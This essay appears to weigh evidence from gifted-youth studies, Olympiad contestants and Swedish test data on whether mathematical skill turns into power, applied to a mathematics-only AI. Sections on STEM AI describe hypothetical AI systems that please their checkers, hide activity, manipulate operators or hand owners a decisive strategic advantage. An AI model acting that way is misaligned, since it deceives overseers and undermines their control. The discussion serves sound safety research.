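# Human mathematicians as evidence on whether mathematical skill converts into worldly power

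## The question and the argument from mathematicians

Mathematicians rarely hold political, military or economic power, but their work has sometimes given a great deal of it to the governments and firms that employed them. People cite both facts when debating how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system could change the world if it were far better than any human at mathematics but had no other ability. Those who expect little note that most human mathematicians have no influence outside their subject, while those who expect more point to wartime codebreakers, analysts who worked on nuclear strategy and traders who grew rich on statistics.

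Alan Turing is the standard example of a mathematician whose work affected the course of a war. He joined the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park in September 1939, designed the bombe, a machine for attacking the German military's Enigma cipher, and broke the form of Enigma used by the submarines that hunted Atlantic convoys. By 1943, according to the Turing scholar Jack Copeland, the bombes were cracking 84,000 messages a month, and convoys could steer around the submarines. Sale, in *Alan Turing at Bletchley Park in World War II*, quotes a verdict that Turing's work was the biggest factor in breaking naval Enigma, and that in the early days no other cryptographer at Bletchley thought the problem worth tackling.

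Most people of comparable ability have no such influence. Some of the best mathematicians of every generation since 1859 have worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture made that year about a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Their partial results mattered a great deal to other mathematicians but had no practical effect comparable to rerouting a convoy.

### Skill, power and who ends up with it

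Mathematical skill here means the ability to find and prove results in abstract systems. It is narrower than general intelligence and different from skill with people. Worldly power means the ability to change what other people, firms or states do, or what happens to them. Conversion is the process by which a mathematical result or skill gives someone worldly power.

People tend to use "intelligence" to mean both skill and power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distinguish capability from power because they think conflating them has muddled reasoning about advanced AI. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* also distinguishes what makes an individual powerful, in a world of markets and governments, from what makes the human species powerful. Mathematics has surely done a lot for the species, but that is weak evidence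 about whether a person who is good at it can get other people to do things.

The words "for someone" matter in the definition of conversion because the person with the skill is often not the one who gains. A sponsor is the state, firm or person that supplies a mathematician with problems, data, staff and authority. Turing's sponsor was the British state, and he depended on it for staff. On 21 October 1941, he and three colleagues wrote over their managers' heads to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, in a letter that appears in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park*. A shortage of staff was delaying the recovery of the naval keys by at least twelve hours a day, and months of asking through the normal channels had failed. Their results were being used to steer ships across the Atlantic, but they could not hire the twenty or so clerks and twenty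 typists they needed. The next day, Churchill ordered in a handwritten note that they should have everything they needed on extreme priority, and within four weeks the staff were arriving quickly.

Patel (2026) gives a harsher case from engineering in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Anyone measuring how mathematics turns into power therefore has to measure separately the power mathematicians hold themselves and the power they give a sponsor.

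### The proposal to build an AI that never models people

The question matters in practice because AI safety researchers have considered deliberately building a system of roughly this kind. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes one such design, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that its reasoning stayed within those fields. The aim is a system that never develops a working picture of what humans believe, want and will do, which it could use to predict or influence them.

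Hubinger took the reasoning largely from Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an AI that designs a city's transit network and produces a plan that looks good to the people checking it. If the system has learned about transit and nothing about the checkers, the plan probably is good. If it has also learned what checkers approve of, it may have found a plan that merely pleases them. A system that can predict people's mistakes could also more easily break into secure computers, hide its activity and manipulate its operators. Programming errors would matter less in a system that hasn't learned about people. If a bug left the system pursuing the wrong goal without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that goal were something like puzzle-solving than something tied to human preferences.

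Hubinger did not think the restriction made a system safe by itself. He expected that STEM AIs would, in the limit of capability, have goals that conflict with human ones unless developers found ways to prevent it, and he noted that a model confined to technical problems could still build models without that restriction. He also thought the restriction would make a system much less useful, because a system that cannot reason about people cannot help align other AI systems with them. STEM AI might therefore speed up dangerous technology without speeding up the work of making it safe.

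Even so, Hubinger thought this supposedly harmless system could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist them. The advantage would come from solving valuable problems, and his examples, protein folding and nanotechnology, are both about matter. A system restricted to mathematics is narrower than the one he described, so his case for that system's importance does not apply to it without further argument.

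The AI systems that now lead in mathematics were developed differently from STEM AI. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Claude is a large language model, which learned from an enormous body of human writing full of the information about people that STEM AI would exclude. Mathematical ability beyond the human record therefore now exists, but in systems that can also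 write a persuasive letter.

### The argument, premise by premise

A mathematics-only AI, in the strict sense, is a system that its developers train and use only on mathematics, with no data about people or about itself. The argument from mathematicians is a reason for thinking that such a system would matter little to anyone outside mathematics, however good it became. It goes like this:

1. Mathematicians are the best available test of what mathematical skill does for whoever has it.
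2. Few mathematicians hold worldly power.
3. So mathematical skill converts poorly into worldly power.
4. So a mathematics-only AI would be strategically inert, meaning that it would not shift the balance of power between people, firms or states.

Mathematicians are an imperfect test of what mathematical skill can do alone, since they also have bodies, language, legal rights and a lifetime's practice with other people. A defender of the argument can reply that if people with all these advantages and extreme mathematical skill seldom become powerful, a system with only the skill should do worse. This reply is less helpful against the worry that mathematicians may not want power. Someone who spends forty years on prime numbers has usually turned down other careers, and those who did want power may have left the subject early and so not be counted as mathematicians. The evidence on this comes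 from studies that identify mathematically gifted children and follow all of them into adult life, whatever they go on to do. It also matters how far human mathematics is a separate skill, which is disputed. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that people prove theorems with reasoning they first used on tools and on each other.

Whether few mathematicians hold power is a matter of counting, and the figure that counts is the base rate, which is how common an outcome is in a whole group before anyone picks out a case. Turing is no help with it, because people remember Turing for the very reason that the work mattered. "Few" also needs a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adult in 100,000 runs a large company or sits in a cabinet, and that one mathematician in 20,000 does. Then nearly all mathematicians are powerless, and a mathematician is still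 five times as likely as other people to be powerful. (Some writers start from the other end and ask how able the powerful are, among them Patel and also Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, but that is a different proportion and can come out high when the first is low, or the reverse.)

The inference that mathematical skill converts poorly into power because few mathematicians hold power seems to be the weakest part of the argument. It counts only the power that mathematicians keep. Turing had no authority over a typing pool, so he counts as a failure of conversion, although Britain gained a great deal from his work. Testing the inference requires finding cases in which mathematics affected the outside world, identifying who benefited, and estimating the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened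 without the person or the result.

Such estimates are uncertain. Copeland reports that some historians credit Bletchley Park with shortening the war in Europe by as much as two to four years, but he notes that the war might have ended in 1945 anyway, for instance if a nuclear weapon had been dropped on Berlin. A history made up only of successes would also make it look easy to convert mathematical skill into power.

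The last inference, from human mathematicians to an AI, depends on what "inert" means. The system might be inert as an actor, because with no data about people it could not learn from the axioms of arithmetic that they exist, let alone plan around them. Or it might be inert as a tool, of no strategic use to its owner. The low standing of mathematicians is some evidence about an AI's prospects as an actor, but little evidence about its value as a tool.

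*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* argues that people who held a strong theorem-prover could use it in finance, materials science and other fields where someone can state the task formally, then fund larger projects with the profits. They could also use it to attack widely used ciphers or find unknown flaws in software. The essay gives little detail on how any of this would work, and it assumes a system that is also strong in computer science. Kumar and Garrabrant were less sure that an owner would know how to use a solution to theorem proving, because someone must first translate human needs into tasks that don't refer to humans. If that translation is very hard, the difficulty makes the system both safe and nearly worthless.

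Weak evidence suggests that a mathematical discovery can prompt large organizations to act before most people have heard of it. A news aggregator in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists a Washington Post report of December 2026 that technology firms sped up encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned them of an unpublished AI result. The aggregator tags the item as a rumor, and the system that made the discovery probably wasn't limited to mathematics. Any evidence on the last inference has to come from comparing what humans bring to the work that a mathematics-only AI would lack with what such an AI has that no human ever had, such as its speed and ability to run in many copies.

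### Four steps from theorem to power

Converting mathematical skill into worldly power takes four steps, which usually involve several people. Someone poses a useful problem, the result becomes a working tool, someone with authority or money acts on it, and someone keeps the gain.

Suppose a grocery company's trucks leave the depot a quarter empty because the crates come in awkward sizes. A manager notices this useful problem and asks a mathematician for a better way to pack the crates. The mathematician proves that a certain simple rule never wastes more than a tenth of the space. The proof alone doesn't change how the trucks are loaded, so a programmer turns the rule into an instrument, a display that shows the loaders which crate to put in next. The company's director then orders every depot to use it and lays off some of the drivers. The director's decision is the first step that affects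 anyone outside the office. The company pays the mathematician a fixed fee and keeps the savings. If the mathematician had published the rule in a journal instead, rival companies would have copied it, and shoppers might have received most of the gain through lower prices.

The process can stop at any step. The manager may never ask, and then the theorem can be true and known but still useless to the company. The programmer may find that real crates get crushed when loaders follow the rule. A cautious director may decide not to use the software. A better mathematician would not have prevented any of these failures. If a mathematics-only AI replaced the mathematician, the proof might arrive in an hour, with a tighter bound on the wasted space. The company would no longer have to pay the fee, but it would still need the manager, the programmer and the director.

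## What becomes of people with exceptional mathematical talent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) is the main project that has followed mathematically gifted children into adult life, including those who left mathematics. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in the United States in September 1971. Another study covers contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a worldwide competition for high-school students.

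### Children who took a college entrance exam at twelve

Stanley gave children of about 12 the SAT, an exam that Americans normally take at around 17 to get into college. Very able children all get nearly everything right on tests written for their age group, so those tests cannot rank them, but their SAT scores spread out. The first group, from 1972 to 1974, was in the top 1 percent for its age in mathematical reasoning, and the second, from later in the 1970s, was in the top 0.5 percent.

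Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed 1,650 of these people about four decades later, in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2014). Of these, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, 2.3 percent were top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4 percent were attorneys at major firms or organizations. The whole group had produced 7,572 refereed articles, 85 books and 681 patents, and had won $358 million in grants.

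Roughly a third of the participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) had doctorates, and 8 percent had a patent. Among Americans generally, under 2 percent earn a doctorate and about 1 percent secure a patent, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021). The participants' median incomes, about $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women, were more than three times the national medians for people of their age and sex.

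Some of this gap may come from advantages other than talent. Talent searches can miss able children, especially in poor and rural districts, and the developmental psychologist Dona Matthews told Nature (2016) that a heavy emphasis on prediction risks underestimating those children. The children the searches find may therefore have better schools and richer parents than average. But Lubinski and Benbow also found that, within the top 1 percent, the top quarter was much more likely than the bottom quarter to earn doctorates, patents and high incomes. Similar differences remained after researchers controlled for level of education and university quality, so family advantage seems unlikely to explain all of them.

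SMPY later added two more selective groups. One consists of children who, in the early 1980s, scored at least 700 out of 800 on the math part of the SAT, or at least 630 on the verbal part, before turning 13. About one child in 10,000 scores this high. The other consists of students who were starting doctorates in science, engineering or mathematics at top-ranked American programs in 1992. SMPY surveyed both groups at about age 50, in 2017 and 2018. The publication list of Lubinski (2026) contains no newer survey of their careers.

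The table gives results for all four groups at about age 50, with men first and women second. "Other senior post" covers attorneys at major firms, agencies or organizations; top executives at Fortune 500 companies; medical leaders; and officials at or above GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main US federal pay scale.

| Group | Number surveyed | Doctorate | Patent | Tenure at a research university | Other senior post | Median income |
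|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 707 / 452 | 33% / 25% | 6.8% / 3.1% | 4.7% / 1.3% | 8.2% / 6.1% | $140,000 / $80,000 |
| Top 0.5 percent | 330 / 161 | 40% / 38% | 16.7% / 4.3% | 6.4% / 2.5% | 8.7% / 9.9% | $138,000 / $78,000 |
| Top 0.01 percent | 263 / 71 | 51% / 60% | 18.6% / 5.6% | 10.3% / 12.7% | 9.5% / 7.0% | $170,000 / $101,000 |
| Doctoral students | 270 / 255 | 79% / 81% | 39.3% / 29.8% | 15.9% / 11.4% | 3.7% / 6.7% | $150,000 / $105,000 |

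Among the three groups of gifted children, the more talented were much more likely to become professors and hold patents, but hardly more likely to hold senior posts elsewhere. The share of men with tenure more than doubled between the top 1 percent and the top 0.01 percent, while the share in other senior posts rose only from 8.2 to 9.5 percent. The women's figures for those posts show no clear trend, and one of them, 7.0 percent of 71 women, represents only five people. Men in the top 0.01 percent earned about a fifth more than men in the top 1 percent, but roughly half of that difference reflects the general rise in American incomes between the two surveys. The comparison is a little unfair to the more selective groups, because the top 1 percent were three to five years older when they answered and so had more time to be promoted.

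These outcomes measure eminence and income much better than they measure power. A tenured professor of geometry has a secure job and the respect of other geometers, but cannot get many people to do anything. Grants are also weak evidence of power, because someone else decides whether to award the money. A writer on a Columbia University statistics blog (2015), who joined SMPY at age 11, joked about how much the group's $358 million in grants had cost the taxpayer.

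Executives and government officials come closest to holding power, and there are few of them. Top executives make up 2.3 percent of the first two groups, but only about 0.7 percent (eleven people) if only Fortune 500 companies count. Officials at GS-14 or above make up 2.6 percent of the top 1 percent group and 1.2 percent (four people) of the top 0.01 percent group. Even that grade is weak evidence of power, since tens of thousands of Americans hold it and most of them don't make policy. Vanderbilt University's *scary smart* (2014) reports that one member of the top 0.01 percent group advised a US president on national policy. That is probably well above the national rate, but one person is too few to estimate a rate from. The surveys also don't measure any power that participants gave to a sponsor, as Turing did.

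It is also unclear how much of this success comes from mathematical skill. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) replicated the SMPY results with 259 equally able children from a separate talent search at Duke University. By age 40, 37 percent of them had doctorates, 7.5 percent had tenure and 9 percent held patents. But nearly all of these people were far better than a typical PhD holder at both mathematical and verbal reasoning, and they tended to choose fields that suited their greater strength. In SMPY's own top 0.01 percent, those who were much stronger in mathematics tended to go into science and engineering, those who were stronger verbally went into the arts and humanities, and the lawyers fell in between. An attorney at a major firm may owe the job at least as much to verbal ability as to mathematical ability. If anything, these results overstate the effect of mathematical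 skill alone.

### Olympiad contestants

The Olympiad is a purer test of mathematics. Each country sends up to six students to attempt six hard problems. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 through databases of doctorates and mathematical publications. About 22 percent earned a doctorate in mathematics. One percent gave a talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honor in the field, and 0.2 percent won a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

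Small differences in teenage scores predicted later achievement even within this group. Holding the contestant's country and year constant, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted more achievement than points on the easy ones. A gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments.

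A high score might itself help a career, for instance by raising a student's confidence or opening the door to a better university. Agarwal and Gaule discuss this in their online appendix but say they cannot test it directly for scores. Either way, the study shows that mathematical talent leads to mathematical achievement, which is very different from power. It provides little information about the 78 percent who did not take a doctorate in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule looked up current jobs only for medalists, and sorted them into academic mathematics, other academic fields, industry and people with no online profile. These categories do not clearly include political office, although at least one medalist from those years has since held high office.

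### Unwilling, unable or without the chance

Talented people may have little power because they do not want it, lack some other ability it requires, or never had the opportunity. The argument from mathematicians works only if inability is the main reason. If mathematicians tried to gain power and failed, that would be evidence that their skill is of little use for gaining it. But if they never tried, or nobody would have hired them, the skill might still be very useful to someone who wanted power or had a better opportunity.

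The Olympiad data give the best evidence that opportunity matters. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a mathematics doctorate, and they produced 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations. They were no more likely to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs, so they had not just moved to another prominent career. Many others in poorer countries never reach the competition. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but 64 percent of the gold medalists.

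Poorer universities and a lack of money are natural explanations for the gap, but Agarwal and Gaule mention two others. Students in poor countries may enter competitions to get into a good university, without caring much about mathematics for its own sake, or they may have trained harder to reach the same score. Agarwal and Gaule doubt the second explanation, because richer countries probably have better training camps and materials, but they cannot say exactly why the gap exists. Some of the gap still seems likely to be lost opportunity. If a contestant's country can make this much difference in mathematics, it would presumably matter at least as much in politics or business, where connections count for more.

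In SMPY's first two groups, 30 percent of women and 7 percent of men said they would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. When asked what made life worth living, 60 percent of men and 69 percent of women in the top 1 percent group mentioned family, while only 12 and 14 percent mentioned work. Careers that lead to great power usually demand very long hours, so many of these people had effectively ruled them out. Talent may make this more common. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, in an article on the 2014 results, points out that participants had used their abilities to gain resources, which let people follow their preferences.

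Stated preferences are hard to separate from opportunity, though. Men in these groups cared more than women about high incomes, full-time work and making an impact, and they reported working about 11 more hours a week. In the top 1 percent group, 12.9 percent of men and 7.4 percent of women had tenure at a research university or another senior post. Preferences could explain this gap, but many careers were only just opening to women when SMPY began, and people may adjust their ambitions to the opportunities they have. Among the younger doctoral students, the figures were almost equal, at 19.6 percent of men and 18.1 percent of women, although the women still wanted shorter hours than the men.

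Inability is the hardest of the three to observe. Neither the SAT nor the Olympiad measures skill at persuading, bargaining or leading. The male doctoral students, whom SMPY picked for their commitment to science, held other senior posts less than half as often as men in the top 0.01 percent group. The students may have been worse at the work those posts involve, or just preferred laboratory work.

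People often cite Grigori Perelman and Alexander Grothendieck as mathematicians who didn't want the rewards their talent could bring. Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in topology, in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003. He refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010, saying the prize decision was unfair to Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry, left his research institute near Paris in 1970 after learning that some of its money came from the defense ministry. In 1988 he turned down the Crafoord Prize, another large award, and wrote that his professor's salary was more than enough for his needs.

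We can't infer from a refusal what the person could have done. Nobody knows whether Perelman would have been good at running a company or a ministry, because he did not try. He also turned down money and honor rather than power, and a million dollars would not have bought him much influence over the Russian state.

Counting only mathematicians who seek power does not entirely solve the problem. Suppose 5 mathematicians in 100 run for office and 2 win. The success rate is 2 percent among all 100 and 40 percent among those who ran. We can't tell from either figure how the other 95 would have done, since the 5 probably ran because they thought they were suited to it. Whether mathematicians are unable to gain power or uninterested in it matters for AI because the owner of a mathematics-only system decides what to use it for. If mathematicians lack power mainly because they would rather do mathematics,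 that is no reason to expect the owner to be equally uninterested.

Grothendieck is a more useful case than Perelman because he tried to change what governments do. In 1970 he helped found the group Survivre, which campaigned against military research and environmental destruction, and he used much of his time and reputation to support it. The group lasted about five years and did not stop military research. Most campaigns with such large aims fail, whoever leads them, so the group's failure is weak evidence that he lacked political ability, but it is better evidence than the prizes he refused.

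## How able the powerful are, and what that shows

Researchers can also study how often ability and power go together by starting with powerful people and looking up their test scores from when they were young. The best records come from the Nordic countries, where armies tested nearly every young man for decades and governments keep detailed registers of jobs and incomes. The tests leave out women, and they measure general mental ability rather than mathematical skill.

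Researchers often report such scores in standard deviations (SD), a unit of distance from the average. About one person in six is more than one SD above average, one in 44 more than two, and about one in 32,000 more than four. On the usual IQ scale, one SD is 15 points.

### Chief executives, politicians and top earners

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer studied 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, the men had taken an army test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist had also interviewed each man and given him a single score for qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

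The median head of a large company (one with over $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83 percent of men on the mental test and 92 percent in the interview, and was taller than 74 percent. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The interview got 58 percent of the weight, mental ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. On this combined measure, the median large-company head was in the top 5 percent.

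If half of all large-company heads come from the top 17 percent of men for mental ability, men in that group are about five times as likely as other men to get such a job. By the same reasoning, men in the top 5 percent on the combined measure are 19 times as likely as other men to get one.

Politicians look similar. This table shows some of the average scores on the Swedish army test that Barak and Edelman reproduce from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

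| Occupation | Average ability (SD above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

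Members of parliament are clearly more able than the average man, but the average doctor scores half a standard deviation higher than they do and has much less say over what other people do.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared test scores with later pay for 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about one standard deviation above average. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) similarly reports that differences in occupational prestige among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament are unrelated to their mental ability.

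Luck can produce a plateau like this. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu, in which simulated people go through a series of trials and each success makes the next one more likely. A lucky start helps moderately able people much more than very able people, who would have succeeded in most of the trials anyway. Moderately able people are also far more numerous, so the lucky ones take up many of the top places. As a result, the most successful people in the model can be less able on average than people who have done fairly well.

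The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautioned that the Swedish result might not hold in other countries, and it doesn't seem to hold in Finland or Norway. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied over 350,000 men in each country, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In both countries, ability rose fastest at the very top of the earnings scale. Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, and almost no men in that top group had very low scores.

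In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, an earlier draft that covered only Finland, Terviö (2023) found that 29 percent of men in the top 1 percent of earners had scored in the highest of the army's nine bands. In Sweden, the share in the highest band fell steeply among the top 3 percent of earners. Terviö called the difference a mystery. His figures include income from a man's own business, while the Swedish ones cover only wages, which might explain part of it.

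The plateau is therefore too weak to support a general claim that ability stops mattering at the top. In all three countries, though, top earners are typically about one SD above ordinary men in ability, well short of genius. But pay is a poor measure of power. A man on €60,000 a year is a comfortable professional, and most of the roughly 590 men in the top 1 percent of the Swedish sample probably couldn't change what a government or a large firm does.

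### Would leaders be abler if ability mattered?

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick and powerful information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent on tests like these, about three SD above average. Since leaders don't, Barak and Edelman conclude that the skill has diminishing returns in such jobs. They compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting, where sophisticated models do much better than simple rules a few days ahead, but hardly better over longer periods because the weather becomes unpredictable. Extra intelligence is more useful to an engineer designing a bridge, who can calculate whether it will stand before it is built. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies would do better with smarter chief executives and haven't realized it, given how much they pay for the ones they have.

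Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues more broadly that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for being trustworthy. She knows of no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh all of these. She estimates very roughly that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Many people who become rich and famous through mental ability, such as writers and comedians, do so by displaying it. Scientists and engineers use it to make decisions about the world and less often become rich or famous, although Grace allows that this may be an accident of which fields give most of the rewards to a few winners.

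One reply is that the ablest people often choose other careers. A doctor who scores higher than most members of parliament has usually not tried to get into parliament. Adams and colleagues studied men whose combined traits were better than those of the median large-company head. Only a third of them, about 18,000 men, had gone into management. That was still more than 100 managers for every large-company head, so Adams and colleagues concluded that preferences alone could not explain why talented men don't become heads of large companies. This is right, but partly because there were so few such jobs. Their figures imply only about 140 in the sample, so nearly all of the 18,000 managers had to go without one, however much ability counted.

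The test is also too coarse for us to learn much about exceptional people. The Swedish army sorted men into nine bands, and the top band includes everyone more than 1.75 SD above average, about 4 percent of men. Someone at +2 SD gets the same score as someone at +4 SD, although +4 SD is about 700 times rarer. Only about one man in 1,300 in the top band would be above +4 SD, and the whole sample of Keuschnigg and colleagues should contain about two such men, so we can't learn from these studies how often people like that become powerful. The studies do show that most leaders score below the top band. About 17 percent of large-company heads were in it, roughly four times the share among men in general.

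General ability is again a proxy for mathematical skill here, and the Swedish test has no mathematics section. The Finnish test has an arithmetic section, and Terviö found that earnings rose more strongly with arithmetic scores than with verbal or visual ones. This slightly supports the view that mathematical skill converts well. But the section consists of 40 multiple-choice questions, partly on school material, and scores on it may have little to do with the ability to find new proofs.

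Barak and Edelman also posted their essay on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and some readers there thought the Swedish scores were almost useless as evidence. One objected that chief executives' high pay and above-average ability, taken together, suggest that ability does affect how well companies perform. Another replied that Adams and colleagues had found that, among chief executives, higher scores go with larger firms and higher pay in a nearly straight line. That pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops being useful beyond some modest level. But the relationship is loose. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as ordinary men, and ability, the interview score and height together explained only about a tenth of that premium.

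### A worked example with a correlation of 0.3

A simple model shows that extreme ability can greatly improve a person's chance of becoming powerful even if most powerful people are not exceptionally able. Suppose that ability and power both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 would mean that ability is no help in predicting power and 1 would mean that it predicts power exactly. Each extra standard deviation of ability then raises a person's expected power by 0.3 standard deviations.

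Someone at +4 SD in ability can therefore expect to be at +1.2 SD in power. Other people with the same ability will end up above or below that, with a spread of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95 SD. To be among the most powerful one in a million, a person has to be at about +4.75 SD in power. The chance of getting there is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{4.75 - 1.2}{0.95}\right) \approx \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

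where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point. This is a hundred times the base rate of one in a million, but 9,999 out of 10,000 people with this ability never get there.

In a world of 8 billion people, about 250,000 would be above +4 SD in ability and 8,000 would be among the most powerful one in a million. Only about 25 people would be in both groups, so almost all of the 250,000 would lack that much power. The 8,000 would still have an average ability of about +1.5 SD, which is roughly the top 7 percent. The next table shows how the results change with the correlation.

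| Correlation | Chance of one-in-a-million power for a person at +4 SD | Multiple of the base rate | Average ability of the one-in-a-million powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 165,000 | 6 | +0.5 SD |
| 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | +1.5 SD |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,350 | 740 | +2.5 SD |

Barak and Edelman say that if ability were the key to power, we should expect the most powerful people to average +3 SD. In this model, that would require a correlation of about 0.6 between ability and power. The Swedish scores are good evidence against a correlation that high for general ability, but they don't rule out 0.3. If we treat the 140 or so heads of large companies as the most powerful men in the Swedish sample, their median score fits a correlation of about 0.24, and their median on the combined measure, which includes the interview and height, fits about 0.42. These are rough estimates, and nobody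 seems to have measured the correlation between power and mathematical skill.

The model could easily be wrong at the extremes. If success makes further success more likely, as in Denrell and Liu's simulation, luck produces extreme outcomes more often than a bell curve predicts. Extreme power would then depend more on luck, and the hundredfold advantage would shrink.

### Why the correlation shrinks in a selected group

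People often judge how much mathematical talent matters by looking at mathematicians, who are already a highly selected group. Suppose again that the correlation between ability and power is 0.3 in the whole population, but that we look only at the top 1 percent in ability. Members of this group are fairly similar in ability, with a spread of about 0.31 SD, but they differ almost as much as anyone else in luck, ambition, family connections and everything else that affects power. The correlation within a group like this is

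$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where *r* is the correlation in the population and *u* is the spread of ability in the group as a fraction of the spread in the population. With *r* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.31, it comes to just under 0.1. Ability would explain about 9 percent of the variation in power in the population but only about 1 percent within the group. Statisticians call this range restriction. Someone who spent years in a good mathematics department might reasonably conclude that talent had nothing to do with power, although each extra SD of ability would still add 0.3 SD of expected power, just as it does in the population.

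The same thing happens in a group of powerful people. The 26,000 chief executives are about 2 percent of the men in the Swedish sample. If they were the most powerful 2 percent, a correlation of 0.3 in the population would fall to about 0.1 among them. So we should expect relationships about as weak as those Adams and colleagues found among chief executives, even if ability matters a fair amount in the population.

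A group selected for a mix of traits can be even more misleading. Suppose a firm promotes anyone whose combined ability and charm exceed a threshold. Managers who are weak in one trait then get promoted only if they are strong in the other, so the most able of those promoted will tend to be the least charming. If charm wins the next promotion, ability will look like a handicap. A similar effect might contribute to the slight dip in ability among Sweden's top earners.

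But range restriction can't explain every disappointing result, because it weakens correlations without removing differences between the averages of more and less able groups. In the talent cohorts, the share of men in senior posts outside academia barely rose between the top 1 percent and the top 0.01 percent. A correlation of 0.3 between mathematical talent and holding such posts would have roughly doubled it. Either the correlation is lower than that, or the most talented people preferred to be professors.

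### From the human range to an AI

Even if we knew the correlation among humans, it might not extend to a system far more able than any human. Some LessWrong commenters thought that people differ very little in ability compared with the range of possible minds. If so, other factors could easily outweigh the small differences between people, but a much larger difference could still be decisive.

Grace doubts that humans are so similar. In chess, she points out, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between an amateur and someone making random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997. This is a good reason to think humans vary a lot in some skills, but we can't infer from it how much power someone would gain from a given improvement in skill.

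Barak and Edelman have a more theoretical reason to doubt that a smarter system would be different in kind. Once a computing system passes a threshold of complexity, it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. They think humans passed a similar threshold when they learned to combine their efforts through language and writing, and that individual intelligence has not been the bottleneck since. This alone doesn't seem very reassuring, since "enough time" could mean a thousand years in practice. No study of humans can settle the question, because a smarter system would lie outside the data.

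### Individuals and groups

Grace also argues that people overrate what one brilliant mind can do because they credit individuals with the achievements of whole societies. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person in modern America can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from shared, accumulated knowledge and from institutions that let strangers cooperate. Someone twice as clever as everyone else today would earn more money and buy more of the same technology, rather than have technology twice as good.

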